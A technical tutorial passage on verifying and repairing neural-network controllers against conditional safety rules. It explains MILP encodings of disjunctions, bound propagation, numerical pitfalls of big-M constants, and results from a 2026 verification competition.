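The approach also works when the barrier function is a neural network. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) reports that linear bounds outperformed tools based on SMT solvers (which combine logical reasoning with arithmetic) and handled significantly larger networks.

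The tool may run out of time and return no answer. This is most likely where a rule holds with no margin, because even tight bounds may not be tight enough to prove it. Li and colleagues, for instance, leave out a small area around the equilibrium when they verify that a continuous-time system is stable. The region being checked must also be a box, so any other shape has to be written into the rule as a condition.

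The query language may be another obstacle. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows multiplication but has no sine or cosine. A benchmark on electricity grids avoids this problem by adding layers to the network that use sines, cosines and squares to calculate how badly each constraint is broken. The query then only has to compare that number with a tolerance. Roy and colleagues explain that tools may also decline queries that use multiplication. The 2026 competition had a nonlinear benchmark on adaptive cruise control, but it was in the extended track, for which Ladner and colleagues list scores for only six of the 13 tools.

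### Predicting the consequences of an action

Sometimes no formula connects the network's output to the quantity the rule constrains. For example, the pressure on a prosthesis wearer's heel depends on both the ankle angle and how the person walks. Majd and colleagues (2024) train a second network to predict such quantities from the current state and the action, then adjust the controller until the predictions satisfy the rule.

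The training loss is the squared difference between the old and new controllers' outputs, plus two penalties for each constraint g ≤ 0. One penalty is proportional to the violation, max(0, g), and the other to its square. The method increases the penalty weights after each round of gradient descent and stops when every training sample satisfies the constraints.

The method requires all the constraints to hold together, and none of the experiments includes an "or". We could write the ankle rule's consequence as max(0, y - 1) · max(0, 3 - y) = 0, since the product is 0 exactly when y ≤ 1 or y ≥ 3. But at y = 2, in the middle of the forbidden range, this product has slope 0, so the penalty would not push y either way. A mixed-integer solver avoids this problem by comparing the two sides of the "or" directly.

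Majd and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated robot in a hospital. They drove it by joystick for half an hour to provide examples, and let it wander for three hours to train a collision predictor. On 200 test runs, repair raised the share of runs that reached the goal from 68.7% to 98.1%, and the share of safe samples from 74.4% to 97.8%. Two reinforcement learning methods, which learn by trial and error, needed at least 15 more hours of simulation to reach the goal about as often, but they were slightly safer, with 99.4% to 99.9% of samples safe. When the collision predictor was less than 96% accurate, the robot reached its goal in fewer than 90% of runs.

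For the prosthesis, the safety rule limited the predicted heel pressure to 50 newtons per square centimetre over the next 30 time steps. The repair corrected at least 99% of the unsafe test samples, and the measured pressures stayed within the limit in real walking tests, though with only one person. The repair also increased the error in the ankle angle on inputs that had already been safe, by 2% when the controller could read the pressure sensors and by 30% when it couldn't.

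These results are good but weaker than a proof, because the method checks the rule only at the samples and uses the predicted pressure, which may differ from the real pressure. Majd and colleagues suggest running a verification tool afterwards and adding any violations it finds to the training data.

### Rules that compare several runs

A monotonicity rule for an ACAS Xu network compares its scores for two encounters. For example, we might require that moving an intruder closer, with everything else the same, never improves the score for "clear of conflict". Lower scores are better, so a counterexample is a pair of encounters that differ only in distance, in which the closer one has the lower score. The rule still consists of linear inequalities, but they involve the inputs and outputs of two copies of the network, so the query has ten inputs instead of five and 600 ReLUs instead of 300.

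Under VNN-LIB 1.0, people had to merge the copies into one large network before verifying it. Roy and colleagues point out that this prevented solvers from sharing bounds between the copies, and that the file they verified was not the one that would run on the device. In version 2.0, a query can declare two networks and mark them as equal, or as isomorphic if they have the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity queries and 50 queries about isomorphic networks, all based on ACAS Xu.

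An isomorphic pair could help check the side effects of a repair. For example, we could require that wherever the original ankle network obeyed the rule, the repaired network's output stays within 0.5 degrees of the original output. This is a conditional rule over two networks, and all its inequalities are linear.

One copy of the network is enough if we fix one of the runs in advance. For networks that estimate an aircraft component's remaining life, some of the competition's rules start from a recorded set of sensor readings and shift them by 5% to 20%. The output for the recorded readings is a known number, so only the run on the shifted readings contains variables.

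### Rules over time

Whether a limit on ankle speed involves more than one run of the network depends on the network's inputs and outputs. The prosthesis controller from 2024 outputs 30 successive ankle angles at once, so a limit on the difference between neighbouring angles is an ordinary linear rule. If a network outputs only the current angle, the limit can be expressed over a single run only if the previous angle is an input. Otherwise the rule covers two runs, and we also need to describe how the leg can move between them.

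Rules about where a robot will end up always need a model of its motion, because each command affects the network's next input. To show that a robot stays out of an obstacle for ten steps, we could chain ten copies of its network, with the motion model between them. This fits the form only if the motion model is piecewise linear and the obstacle has flat sides.

Another option is to work one step at a time. Li and colleagues calculate a box that contains every state the system could reach after one step, use it as the starting region for the next, and repeat. If none of the boxes touches the obstacle, the robot is safe for that many steps. The boxes may be much too large, though. Suppose a position is between -1 and 1, and the controller moves the robot halfway towards 0. The next position is between -0.5 and 0.5. But if we bound the position and the movement separately and add the results,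 we get -1.5 to 1.5, so the box grows when it should shrink. Linear bounds that express the movement in terms of the position avoid this within a step, but reducing the result to a box loses some of that information each time.

Neither approach can prove that a robot will *never* hit the obstacle, as that would take infinitely many steps. A barrier function h can, because it turns the requirement into a conditional rule about a single moment: if the robot is outside the obstacle, h must not fall too fast. A Lyapunov function V does something similar for stability. It is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and the rule might be "if V is below 5, the next state must be inside the box and V must fall by at least 10%". A system that obeys this rule has at most 35% of its original V after ten steps, and continues to approach the target. Finding a suitable h or V is difficult, and for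 a complicated system engineers may have to train another network to provide it.

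## Turning "or" into binary variables for a solver

A clause holds as soon as one of its inequalities does, but a solver enforces every inequality in its input. The big-M encoding gets round this by giving each inequality a switch. We write each disjunct as f ≤ 0, where f is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant, and replace it with

> f ≤ M(1 - b),

where b is a binary variable and M is a constant. Each disjunct has its own b and M. When b = 1, the right side is 0 and the original inequality applies. When b = 0, the inequality only requires f ≤ M, which every point satisfies if M is at least the largest value f can take. One more constraint, b1 + b2 + ... + bn ≥ 1, makes the solver switch on at least one of the n disjuncts.

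For the full ankle rule, suppose the thigh angle t lies between -20 and 30 and the ankle angle y between -10 and 20. If we allow equality at the edges of the box, the clause becomes:

> t ≤ -2 + 32(1 - b1)
> t ≥ -0.5 - 19.5(1 - b2)
> y ≤ 1 + 19(1 - b3)
> y ≥ 3 - 13(1 - b4)
> b1 + b2 + b3 + b4 ≥ 1

With the thigh at 10 and the ankle at 0, the second and third disjuncts both hold, so the solver may set b2, b3 or both to 1. A value of 0 means only that the solver isn't enforcing the inequality, which may still hold. A clause therefore needs just one inequality per disjunct. The general recipe in Gurobi's *How can I model more general conditional statements?* needs two inequalities and a small margin ε for each condition, because it makes a binary variable equal 1 exactly when the condition is true.

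### One binary variable for two alternatives

If we know that the thigh is at -1, the first two disjuncts are false and we can drop them. That leaves "y ≤ 1, or y ≥ 3", and a single binary variable can switch one inequality off as it switches the other on:

> y ≤ 1 + 19b
> y ≥ 3 - 13(1 - b)

With b = 0, these become y ≤ 1 and y ≥ -10. With b = 1, they become y ≤ 20 and y ≥ 3. The constants 19 and 13 are as small as they can be, since they are the distances from 1 to 20 and from -10 to 3.

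A solver usually starts with the linear relaxation, in which b can be any number from 0 to 1, because this is much easier to solve. With b = 0.5, the constraints are y ≤ 10.5 and y ≥ -3.5, which allow y = 2, a value in the middle of the forbidden range.

Better constants would not exclude the gap between the two permitted intervals, because any linear relaxation is convex. The smallest convex set that contains both intervals, their convex hull, is the whole range from -10 to 20.

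The solver therefore has to branch. In the earlier search for the permitted angle nearest to 2.4, the relaxation returns 2.4 itself. The solver then splits the problem in two, one part for each value of b, and keeps the better solution, y = 3. With more binary variables, it may have to split each part again, but it can discard any part whose relaxation has a worse optimum than the best solution found so far. This method is called branch and bound. It works best when the relaxation is tight, meaning that it allows few points that the original constraints forbid. Albarghouthi notes that without disjunctions the verification problem could be solved in polynomial time.

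### A ReLU is also an "or"

For a ReLU with input z and output r, the disjunction is "z ≥ 0 and r = z, or z ≤ 0 and r = 0". If z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the big-M constraints are:

> r ≥ 0
> r ≥ z
> r ≤ z - l(1 - b)
> r ≤ ub

When b = 1, the second and third constraints force r to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. When b = 0, the first and fourth force r to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. Majd and colleagues use these constraints in their repair program.

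The relaxation depends heavily on l and u. Suppose z = 0, so the ReLU's true output is 0. If l = -4 and u = 6, the relaxation allows any output up to 2.4 (with b = 0.4). If we know only that z is between -100 and 100, it allows any output up to 50. The next layer receives this error as part of its input, so loose bounds early in a network also weaken the relaxation of later layers.

### Big-M or convex hull

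The main alternative to big-M is the convex-hull encoding, which comes from disjunctive programming, the study of optimisation problems with "or" in their constraints. It makes a copy of each variable for each alternative. For the ankle, we write y = p + q, with

> -10(1 - b) ≤ p ≤ 1 - b
> 3b ≤ q ≤ 20b

When b = 0, q must be 0 and y = p lies between -10 and 1. When b = 1, p must be 0 and y = q lies between 3 and 20. When b = 0.5, y can be anything from -3.5 to 10.5, as before. The copies don't tighten the relaxation here because big-M already gives the convex hull.

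They do help with a ReLU that has several inputs. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with z = x1 + x2 - 1.5 and both inputs between 0 and 1, so l = -1.5 and u = 0.5. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, z is -0.5 and the true output is 0, but with b = 0.5 the big-M constraints allow an output of 0.25.

The convex-hull encoding splits each input into an "off" part and an "on" part. Each on part lies between 0 and b, and the output r is the sum of the two on parts minus 1.5b. Since x2 = 0, the on part of x2 is 0, and the on part of x1 is at most b. So r is at most b - 1.5b = -0.5b. But r can't be negative, so b and r must both be 0, which is the right answer.

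The difference can be much larger. Suppose a ReLU sums ten inputs, each between -1 and 1, and the inputs alternate between 1 and -1. The sum is 0, and the convex-hull encoding allows only an output of 0, while big-M allows any output from 0 to 5.

The convex-hull encoding can also help with a safety rule. Take the clause "y0 ≤ y2, or y1 ≤ y2" from the weak-left rule, and suppose all scores are between 0 and 1. Scores of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25 break the clause, but they satisfy the big-M relaxation with both binary variables at 0.5. The convex-hull encoding excludes them because it implies y0 + y1 - y2 ≤ 1, and here the left side is 1.25. It still allows scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, which also break the clause, so the solver may have to branch anyway.

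A tighter relaxation requires a larger encoding. The ankle controller has 40 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 ReLUs. Big-M needs 136 continuous variables to encode these layers, one for each input and one for each ReLU's output. The convex-hull encoding needs 3,464 by Anderson and colleagues' formula, because every ReLU has its own copy of all its inputs. Both encodings use the same number of binary variables.

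Anderson and colleagues timed both encodings on two networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks had the same 692 ReLUs, but the training of the second penalised large weights. For each network, the team posed 100 problems, asking whether a small change to an image could make a particular wrong digit score higher than the right one. The solver had 30 minutes for each problem. These were the average times (geometric means, with an adjustment for very short runs):

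| Encoding | Standard training | Training with a penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| Convex hull | 890 s | 1,120 s |
| Big-M with added cuts | 174 s | 9 s |

On the first network, big-M ran out of time on 79 problems and the convex-hull encoding on only 19. On the second, big-M was faster. Bounds on z showed that 73% of the second network's ReLUs were always on or always off for the images in question, compared with 28% in the first network. These ReLUs need no binary variables, which greatly helped the big-M methods but not the convex-hull encoding.

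The third method was the fastest on average for both networks. It starts with big-M and adds tighter inequalities, called cuts, only when the solution of the current relaxation violates them. In the two-input example, one such cut is r ≤ x2 - 0.5b, which excludes the false output of 0.25. Each subset of a ReLU's inputs gives a possible cut, which is far too many to list, but finding the most violated one takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

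In *P-split formulations*, Kronqvist, Misener and Tsay (2022) propose intermediate encodings that divide a ReLU's inputs into a few groups and apply the convex-hull encoding to the groups' subtotals instead of the individual inputs. They tested these encodings on 320 problems, 200 of which involved networks with two hidden layers of 50 or 75 ReLUs. The full convex-hull encoding was impractical for these networks because even on the smallest, the solver needed more than five minutes before it could start branching.

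On the slowest class of network problems, big-M took 176 seconds on average and the encoding with four groups took 124. With 50 groups, the number of cases the solver explored fell from about 1.36 million to 315,000, but the average time rose to 1,109 seconds because each case took much longer. On one class of clustering problems, however, big-M hadn't finished after 30 minutes, while the convex-hull encoding took about a minute and the best grouping took less than four seconds.

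For a ReLU network, big-M with good bounds is a sensible starting point, and cuts or a few groups are options if it proves too slow. For the ankle consequence alone, there is no reason to use anything other than big-M.

### Letting software write the encoding

Pyomo.GDP, part of the Python modelling library Pyomo, lets users write the "or" directly and choose an encoding afterwards. Majd and colleagues used it in their 2021 repair program to write each ReLU as a two-way disjunction. The ankle consequence would look like this:

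```
from pyomo.environ import *
from pyomo.gdp import *

m = ConcreteModel()
m.y = Var(bounds=(-10, 20))

m.low = Disjunct()
m.low.c = Constraint(expr=m.y <= 1)
m.high = Disjunct()
m.high.c = Constraint(expr=m.y >= 3)

m.rule = Disjunction(expr=[m.low, m.high])
TransformationFactory('gdp.bigm').apply_to(m)
```

Changing `gdp.bigm` to `gdp.hull` in the last line gives the convex-hull encoding. According to Pyomo's documentation, the big-M version estimates each constant from the variables' bounds and reports an error if it can't. The convex-hull version needs upper and lower bounds on every variable in the disjuncts.

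By default, Pyomo switches on exactly one disjunct rather than at least one. This makes no difference to a single clause, because an inequality that is switched off may still hold. It can matter if the user adds logical conditions linking the switches of different clauses.

### Choosing M by interval arithmetic

If M is too small, the encoding forbids points that the rule allows. For example, with y ≤ 1 + 10b, the ankle could never go above 11 degrees, even with b = 1. In a repair, this only reduces the choice of solutions, though it may leave none. It is more dangerous in verification, because bounds on a ReLU that are too narrow may exclude the input that breaks the rule, and the solver would then report an invalid proof.

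Interval arithmetic gives constants that are always large enough. It computes a range for each number in the network, one layer at a time. To find the upper bound of a weighted sum, we use the upper bound of every input with a positive weight and the lower bound of every input with a negative weight. For the lower bound, we do the reverse.

Consider a network with one input x between -2 and 3, two ReLUs, and the output y = r1 - r2:

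- The first ReLU receives z1 = 2x + 1, which lies between -3 and 7. So l = -3, u = 7, and r1 is between 0 and 7.
- The second receives z2 = x + 2, which lies between 0 and 5. It is never negative, so r2 = z2 and we need no binary variable.
- The output therefore lies between 0 - 5 = -5 and 7 - 0 = 7.

If this output had to be at most 1 or at least 3, the constants would be 7 - 1 = 6 and 3 - (-5) = 8, giving y ≤ 1 + 6b and y ≥ 3 - 8(1 - b).

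These bounds are valid but too wide. The output could be 7 only if r1 were 7 and r2 were 0, but r1 = 7 requires x = 3 and r2 = 0 requires x = -2. Interval arithmetic misses this conflict because it bounds r1 and r2 separately, and the error tends to grow from layer to layer. We can find better bounds by solving two linear programs, which minimise and maximise y over the linear relaxation. Here they give -1.5 and 2, which is the exact range. An output of 3 or more is then impossible, so the rule reduces to y ≤ 1 and needs no binary variable.

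In a repair, the weights are unknown as well, so Majd and colleagues limit how far each weight may move and include those ranges in the calculation. Suppose a ReLU in the layer under repair has known inputs 2 and -1, weights 1 and 3, and a constant of 0.5, so that z = -0.5. If both weights and the constant can each move by up to 0.1, z can change by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.4. It stays between -0.9 and -0.1, and the ReLU is always off for this sample. If they can move by up to 0.2, the range is -1.3 to 0.3 and the ReLU needs a binary variable, so allowing larger changes makes the problem harder to solve.

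### When M is too large

Setting M to 1,000,000 instead of calculating it can let the solver return an answer that breaks the rule. The ankle constraints would be y ≤ 1 + 1,000,000b and y ≥ 3 - 1,000,000(1 - b), which are correct if b is exactly 0 or 1. But solvers work with rounded numbers and accept values that are only nearly whole. Gurobi, the commercial solver that Majd and colleagues use, has a default tolerance of 0.00001. If b = 0.00001, Gurobi treats it as 0, which should enforce y ≤ 1. The constraint is actually y ≤ 1 + 10, so the angle can exceed the limit by up to 10 degrees. An ankle angle of 2 satisfies both constraints, and the solver may return it even though the rule forbids it.

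With M = 19, the same tolerance allows an ankle angle of at most 1.00019. A margin of 0.01 degrees, as suggested earlier for repairs, easily covers the excess of 0.00019. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives the same advice for a similar example, where reducing M from 1,000,000 to 1,000 cuts the possible error from almost 10 to about 0.01.

Tightening the tolerance is a less satisfactory fix. The smallest value Gurobi accepts is 0.000000001, which would reduce the error with M = 1,000,000 to 0.001. But Gurobi's *IntFeasTol* warns that very tight tolerances may make the solver much slower, and *Integrality*, a page in the manual for the modelling system AIMMS, warns that Gurobi may then wrongly conclude that a problem has no solution.

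Another option is an indicator constraint, such as "if b = 0, then y ≤ 1", which the user can write without choosing an M. Gurobi recommends these when the user can't find tighter bounds or rescale the variables, because they may be more accurate, though they often take longer to solve. AIMMS's *Indicator Constraints* advises against using them where big-M causes no trouble, and constants of 19 and 13 shouldn't cause any.

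The same error can occur inside a ReLU. If l = -1,000,000 and b = 0.99999, the solver treats the ReLU as on, but the constraint r ≤ z - l(1 - b) lets its output exceed z by 10. The solver's solution can then differ from what the actual network computes. After a repair, it is therefore worth running the actual network with its new weights on every sample and checking the rule directly.

In verification, a loose tolerance by itself leads to false counterexamples, which we can detect in the same way. Badly scaled coefficients can also make the solver miss real counterexamples. Gurobi's documentation describes a solvable test problem whose variables were randomly rescaled by factors of up to 100 million. The solver stopped almost at once and reported that the problem was "infeasible or unbounded". This was an extreme case, with coefficients ranging from about 10^-13 to 10^15. But in verification,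 "infeasible" means that no counterexample exists, so this error could look like a proof. Gurobi recommends keeping the coefficients within six orders of magnitude of one another.

### When the condition needs no binary variable

A condition that depends only on a known input needs no binary variable, because we can check it before the solver starts. At a recorded thigh angle of 10, the ankle rule already holds, so we add nothing. At -1, we add the two constraints with a single binary variable b. We need the four-variable encoding from the start of this section only if the thigh angle is also unknown.

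If the consequence is a single inequality, we don't need even that one variable. For "if the thigh is between -2 and -0.5, the ankle must be at most 1", we add y ≤ 1 for each sample that meets the condition and nothing for the others. For "if P then Q else R", we add the constraints for Q to samples where P is true and those for R to samples where P is false. Only conditions that mention the network's output keep their binary variables, because they have to stay in the clause.

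For verification, the thigh angle is unknown, but the negated ankle rule contains no "or", so the solver needs binary variables only for the ReLUs.

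## Verifying that a network obeys the rule

To verify a conditional rule, we search for an input that breaks it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the input region by giving every input a lower and an upper bound. Such a region is a box.
2. Keep only the inputs that meet the condition.
3. Negate the consequence.
4. Search the remaining region for an input whose output satisfies the negated consequence. If no such input exists, the network obeys the rule everywhere in the region.

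We can do all four by hand for the small network from the discussion of interval arithmetic, which computes r1 = max(0, 2x + 1) and r2 = max(0, x + 2) and outputs y = r1 - r2. Suppose x lies between -2 and 3, and the rule is "if x is at most 1, y must be at most 1 or at least 3". The condition narrows the range of x to -2 through 1. A counterexample would be an x in that range that gives a y between 1 and 3.

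In this range, 2x + 1 lies between -3 and 3. The straight line from (-3, 0) to (3, 3) lies on or above the ReLU's graph, so r1 is at most 0.5(2x + 1) + 1.5, which is x + 2. Since r2 is exactly x + 2, y is at most 0 and the rule holds. Without step 2, the search would have found x = 3, where y = 7 - 5 = 2, and reported a violation at an input that the rule doesn't cover.

For the ankle controller, the region consists of bounds on its 40 inputs. The condition concerns only the latest thigh angle, so step 2 changes only that input's range, to between -2 and -0.5. The search then takes a single query. A MILP solver needs at most 96 binary variables for it, one for each ReLU and none for the rule.

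An "else" branch may need more than one box. Thigh angles below -2 and above -0.5 form two separate ranges, so we would check the requirement R once in each.

A rule with several clauses needs one query per clause, so the weak-left rule needs three. All three queries must end in a proof to show that the network obeys the rule, but one counterexample shows that it doesn't. The queries are independent, so they can run on different machines.

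### Three ways to hand over a disjunction

Some verifiers accept only a single inequality on a single output, and others accept a list of inequalities but no "or". Researchers have found several ways to rewrite rules for these tools.

**A max unit.** Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, replace each "or" with a unit that outputs the largest of its inputs. We first write each disjunct as a margin, a number that is at least 0 when the disjunct holds. For the ankle consequence, the margins are 1 - y and y - 3, and the new output is

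> m = max(1 - y, y - 3).

The rule fails at y = 1.8, where m is -0.8, and holds at y = 0.9, where m is 0.1. To check the rule over the whole region, the verifier only has to minimise m there. A negative minimum gives a counterexample, while a positive one proves the rule and is the smallest margin by which it holds.

An "and" becomes a minimum, which we can build from a max unit by reversing the signs of its inputs and output. Any combination of "and" and "or" therefore reduces to one number. For the weak-left rule, that number is min(y2, y3, y4) - min(y0, y1). If clear of conflict scores 1, weak left 5, weak right 3 and the strong turns 6 and 7, the result is 3 - 1 = 2, so these scores obey the rule.

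If a verifier supports only ReLUs, we can use max(a, b) = max(0, a - b) + b. The last term must also pass through the layer of ReLUs, so we add a constant that keeps it from going negative, and subtract the constant afterwards. If the ankle angle is never below -10, this gives

> m = max(0, 4 - 2y) + max(0, y + 10) - 13.

At y = 1.8, this is 0.4 + 11.8 - 13 = -0.8, as before. The second ReLU is always on, so the verifier never has to consider two cases for it, but it may have to for the first. As Bunel and colleagues point out, the conversion doesn't make the problem any easier. It does allow a single procedure to handle rules with several "or"s, which the Reluplex paper had to break into separate queries.

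**Extra ReLUs.** Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, needed networks with one output because their method merges neurons into a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. In their example, the description of a counterexample is "y2 > y1 or y2 > y3". They add two ReLUs and a sum:

> t1 = max(0, y2 - y1), t2 = max(0, y2 - y3), z = t1 + t2.

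The sum z is positive exactly when at least one of the two inequalities holds. If the outputs are 5, 4 and 2, then t1 = 0, t2 = 2 and z = 2, so these outputs are a counterexample. If the outputs are 5, 1 and 2, then z = 0 and the network behaved correctly.

The rule is "y2 ≤ y1 and y2 ≤ y3", so a counterexample violates the first clause or the second. The extra neurons let one query check both clauses. Elboher and colleagues note that the number of added neurons is typically negligible, including for ACAS Xu. Unlike a max unit, the sum doesn't measure how far an output is from breaking the rule, because it is 0 for every output that obeys it.

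DNNV, the translation tool described earlier, instead negates the rule, writes the result in DNF and creates a separate verification problem for each alternative. It can also add layers that classify each output as a violation or not, so that tools that check only robustness can handle the problem.

The paper's example rule about coats produces only one problem, because the negated rule contains no "or". If the rule required "pullover" to score at least as high as both "bag" and "sneaker", a counterexample could break either requirement. There would then be two problems, and the rule would hold only if neither had a solution.

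In 2021, Shriver and colleagues reported that DNNV increased verifiers' support for existing benchmarks from 30% to 74%. Splitting a rule into separate problems also shows which part of it fails, but the verifier may repeat much of its work on the network for each problem. Agate, which Shriver entered in the 2026 competition, instead combines all the problems into one network.

### When different disjuncts hold at different inputs

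Proving that one disjunct holds throughout the region is enough to verify a clause, but a clause can be true everywhere even if no single disjunct is.

The clause "y0 ≤ y2, or y1 ≤ y2" from the weak-left rule can hold throughout a region even if neither disjunct does. For example, if the scores in a region depend on one input x between -1 and 1, with y0 = x, y1 = -x and y2 = 0.5, the clause is true for every x because x and -x cannot both exceed 0.5. But only the second disjunct holds at x = 0.8, and only the first holds at x = -0.8. Their margins, 0.5 - x for the first and 0.5 + x for the second, each fall to -0.5 at one end of the region.

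Splitting the region at x = 0 solves the problem:

| Part of the region | Lowest value of 0.5 - x | Lowest value of 0.5 + x | Disjunct proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 to 1 | -0.5 | -0.5 | neither |
| -1 to 0 | 0.5 | -0.5 | y0 ≤ y2 |
| 0 to 1 | -0.5 | 0.5 | y1 ≤ y2 |

The split can be at any point from -0.5 to 0.5, because both disjuncts hold throughout that range. If y2 were 0.01, they would both hold only from -0.01 to 0.01, and a verifier that didn't happen to split there would need many more pieces.

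A linear program can settle this example without a split. The negated clause requires both x > 0.5 and -x > 0.5, and adding these inequalities gives 0 > 1, which is impossible. The split was necessary only because we bounded each disjunct separately.

The ankle consequence behaves differently because its two disjuncts don't overlap. A ReLU network's output changes continuously, so it cannot go from below 1 to above 3 without passing through the forbidden range. If the network obeys the rule for every input in a box where the condition always holds, its output must therefore stay below 1 or stay above 3 across the whole box.

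### How α,β-CROWN handles "or" and "and"

α,β-CROWN automates the kind of splitting shown in the table. As Li and colleagues explain in their tutorial, it bounds all the disjuncts in a clause together, as in the robot example, and splits any piece of the region where it cannot prove one of them.

When a rule joins requirements with "and", the tool keeps a separate entry for each one in its list of unfinished work, and the rule holds only when no entries remain. The tool converts more complicated rules to conjunctive normal form (CNF), a list of clauses joined by "and", in which each clause joins its conditions with "or".

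Take the earlier stability rule, "if V is below 5, the next state must be inside the box and V must fall by at least 10%". If the state consists of two numbers, being inside the box takes four inequalities, and the fall in V takes a fifth. The rule therefore becomes five clauses:

- V ≥ 5, or the first number is above its lower limit
- V ≥ 5, or the first number is below its upper limit
- V ≥ 5, or the second number is above its lower limit
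- V ≥ 5, or the second number is below its upper limit
- V ≥ 5, or V falls by at least 10%

In any piece of the region where V is at least 5 throughout, the bound on V alone proves all five.

The condition has to stay in these clauses because the states with V below 5 don't usually form a box. The ankle condition does describe a box, so it is better to narrow the thigh angle's range before starting. If we kept the full range and wrote the condition as two more disjuncts, the tool might need several cuts just to separate the angles the rule covers from those it doesn't.

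Unlike in VNN-LIB, output constraints in the Python interface specify what should be true, so the user must not negate the rule. The constraints accept only "<" and ">", so for the ankle we would require an angle below 1 or above 3 degrees, which could cause false alarms at exactly 1 or 3 degrees.

### SMT, MILP and bound propagation

Bunel and colleagues use a small network to show how verification methods differ. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between -2 and 2, and computes

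> a = max(0, x1 + x2), b = max(0, -x1 - x2), y = -a - b.

We want to prove that y is always greater than -5. Since a and b cannot both be positive and neither can exceed 4, y never falls below -4.

Reluplex, an early SMT-based verifier, searches for a counterexample by giving every variable a value and correcting the values that conflict. In Bunel and colleagues' example, it starts with every variable at 0, then sets a = 1 and b = 4 to make y = -5. The input to b's ReLU must then be 4, so Reluplex sets x1 and x2 to -2. But this makes the input to a's ReLU -4, so a should be 0 instead of 1.

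Corrections like these could go on forever, so after Reluplex tries to correct the same ReLU several times, it considers the ReLU's two states separately. If a is off, b must be at least 5, which is impossible. If a is on, Reluplex still has to split b, and each of b's states also leads to a contradiction.

A MILP solver begins with the linear relaxation. Both ReLUs receive values between -4 and 4, so the relaxation implies

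> a ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 2
> b ≤ -0.5(x1 + x2) + 2.

Adding these gives a + b ≤ 4, so y is at least -4 and the solver doesn't have to branch. Interval arithmetic would only have shown that a and b are each at most 4, and therefore that y is at least -8, which isn't enough.

Bound propagation can use the same two lines without solving a linear program. It starts from y = -a - b and replaces a and b with their upper bounds. Here x1 and x2 cancel, leaving y ≥ -4. In a deeper network, it repeats the substitution layer by layer until only the inputs remain.

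If a ReLU's input z may be positive or negative, its output is at least αz for any α from 0 to 1, so a verifier can choose α when it needs a lower bound. For the network at the start of this section, with x between -2 and 3, the lower bound on y is α(2x + 1) - (x + 2). Its smallest value over the region is -5 with α = 0 and -3 with α = 1. With α = 0.5, x cancels and the bound is -1.5, the exact minimum of y. α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes automatically, and the α in its name refers to them. The β refers to a technique for using the information gained from splitting a ReLU.

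All these methods are forms of branch and bound, as Bunel and colleagues showed in 2017 for Reluplex and for Planet, another SMT-based tool. The methods differ in how tight their bounds are, how fast they compute them, and what they split. By combining the better parts of existing methods, the team verified networks almost 100 times faster than the previous state of the art.

Their experiments also produced false counterexamples of the kind that large big-M constants can cause. They compared four versions of the encoding on 500 collision-detection problems. Three stopped at the first solution whose output was 0 or less, and some of those solutions weren't real counterexamples. Only the fourth, which kept minimising the output and stopped when it found a negative value, answered every problem correctly.

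Bound propagation needs about as much computation as one backward pass in training, and a graphics processor (GPU) can apply it to tens of thousands of pieces of a region at once. Li and colleagues argue that SMT and MILP methods usually scale poorly because they make little use of such hardware. But each bound may be looser than a linear program's, as in the example with x and -x, so bound propagation may need more splits.

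A verifier can split either the inputs or the ReLUs. Halving the range of every input once gives 32 pieces for ACAS Xu and about a trillion for the ankle controller. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) explain that existing ways of splitting inputs did well on small problems but were slow or ineffective for networks with many inputs, especially those that process images. They developed a quick way to choose which ReLU to split instead. PyRAT, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, splits inputs for small networks and ReLUs for larger ones.

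Some current tools now combine these approaches. α,β-CROWN can pass small networks to a MILP solver, along with the tight bounds it has already computed. NeuralSAT combines bounds with an SMT-style search that learns from contradictions.

For control problems, Li and colleagues recommend working from cheap methods to expensive ones:

1. Use gradient descent to look for a counterexample, starting from many points in the region.
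2. If that fails, compute bounds for the whole region without splitting it.
3. If the bounds are too loose, split the region and repeat, while continuing to look for counterexamples in the smaller pieces.

The third step ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. A timeout tells us nothing about whether the network obeys the rule.

### Results from the 2026 competition

The 2026 verification competition gives the best recent comparison of these tools. It contained 3,618 queries, called instances, with 3,373 of them in the regular track. Each instance pairs a network with a VNN-LIB file and sets a time limit. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one and scored zero for a timeout. Ladner and colleagues then rescaled the scores for each benchmark so that the best tool received 100, making 2,400 the highest possible total across the 24 benchmarks in the regular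 track.

α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. The first three finished in the same order in the extended track. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular queries, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 3,108, although its developers had built it in only two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It combines bound propagation, MILP and branch and bound on a GPU.

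Three benchmarks are especially relevant to conditional rules. The table gives the number of queries that some of the tools solved:

| Tool | ACAS Xu (186 queries) | Cersyve (12) | LSNC-ReLU (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 12 | 80 |
| Vibecheck | 186 | 12 | 80 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 11 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT | 183 | 12 | 0 |
| NNV | 177 | 5 | 9 |
| SuperSimple | 92 | 6 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu benchmark applies four of the ten original rules to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each. In 2017, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, each query had a limit of 116 seconds, and three tools solved all of them, proving the rule in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47. α,β-CROWN often took a second or two. It took 12.9 seconds on one query that eight of the 13 tools failed to solve.

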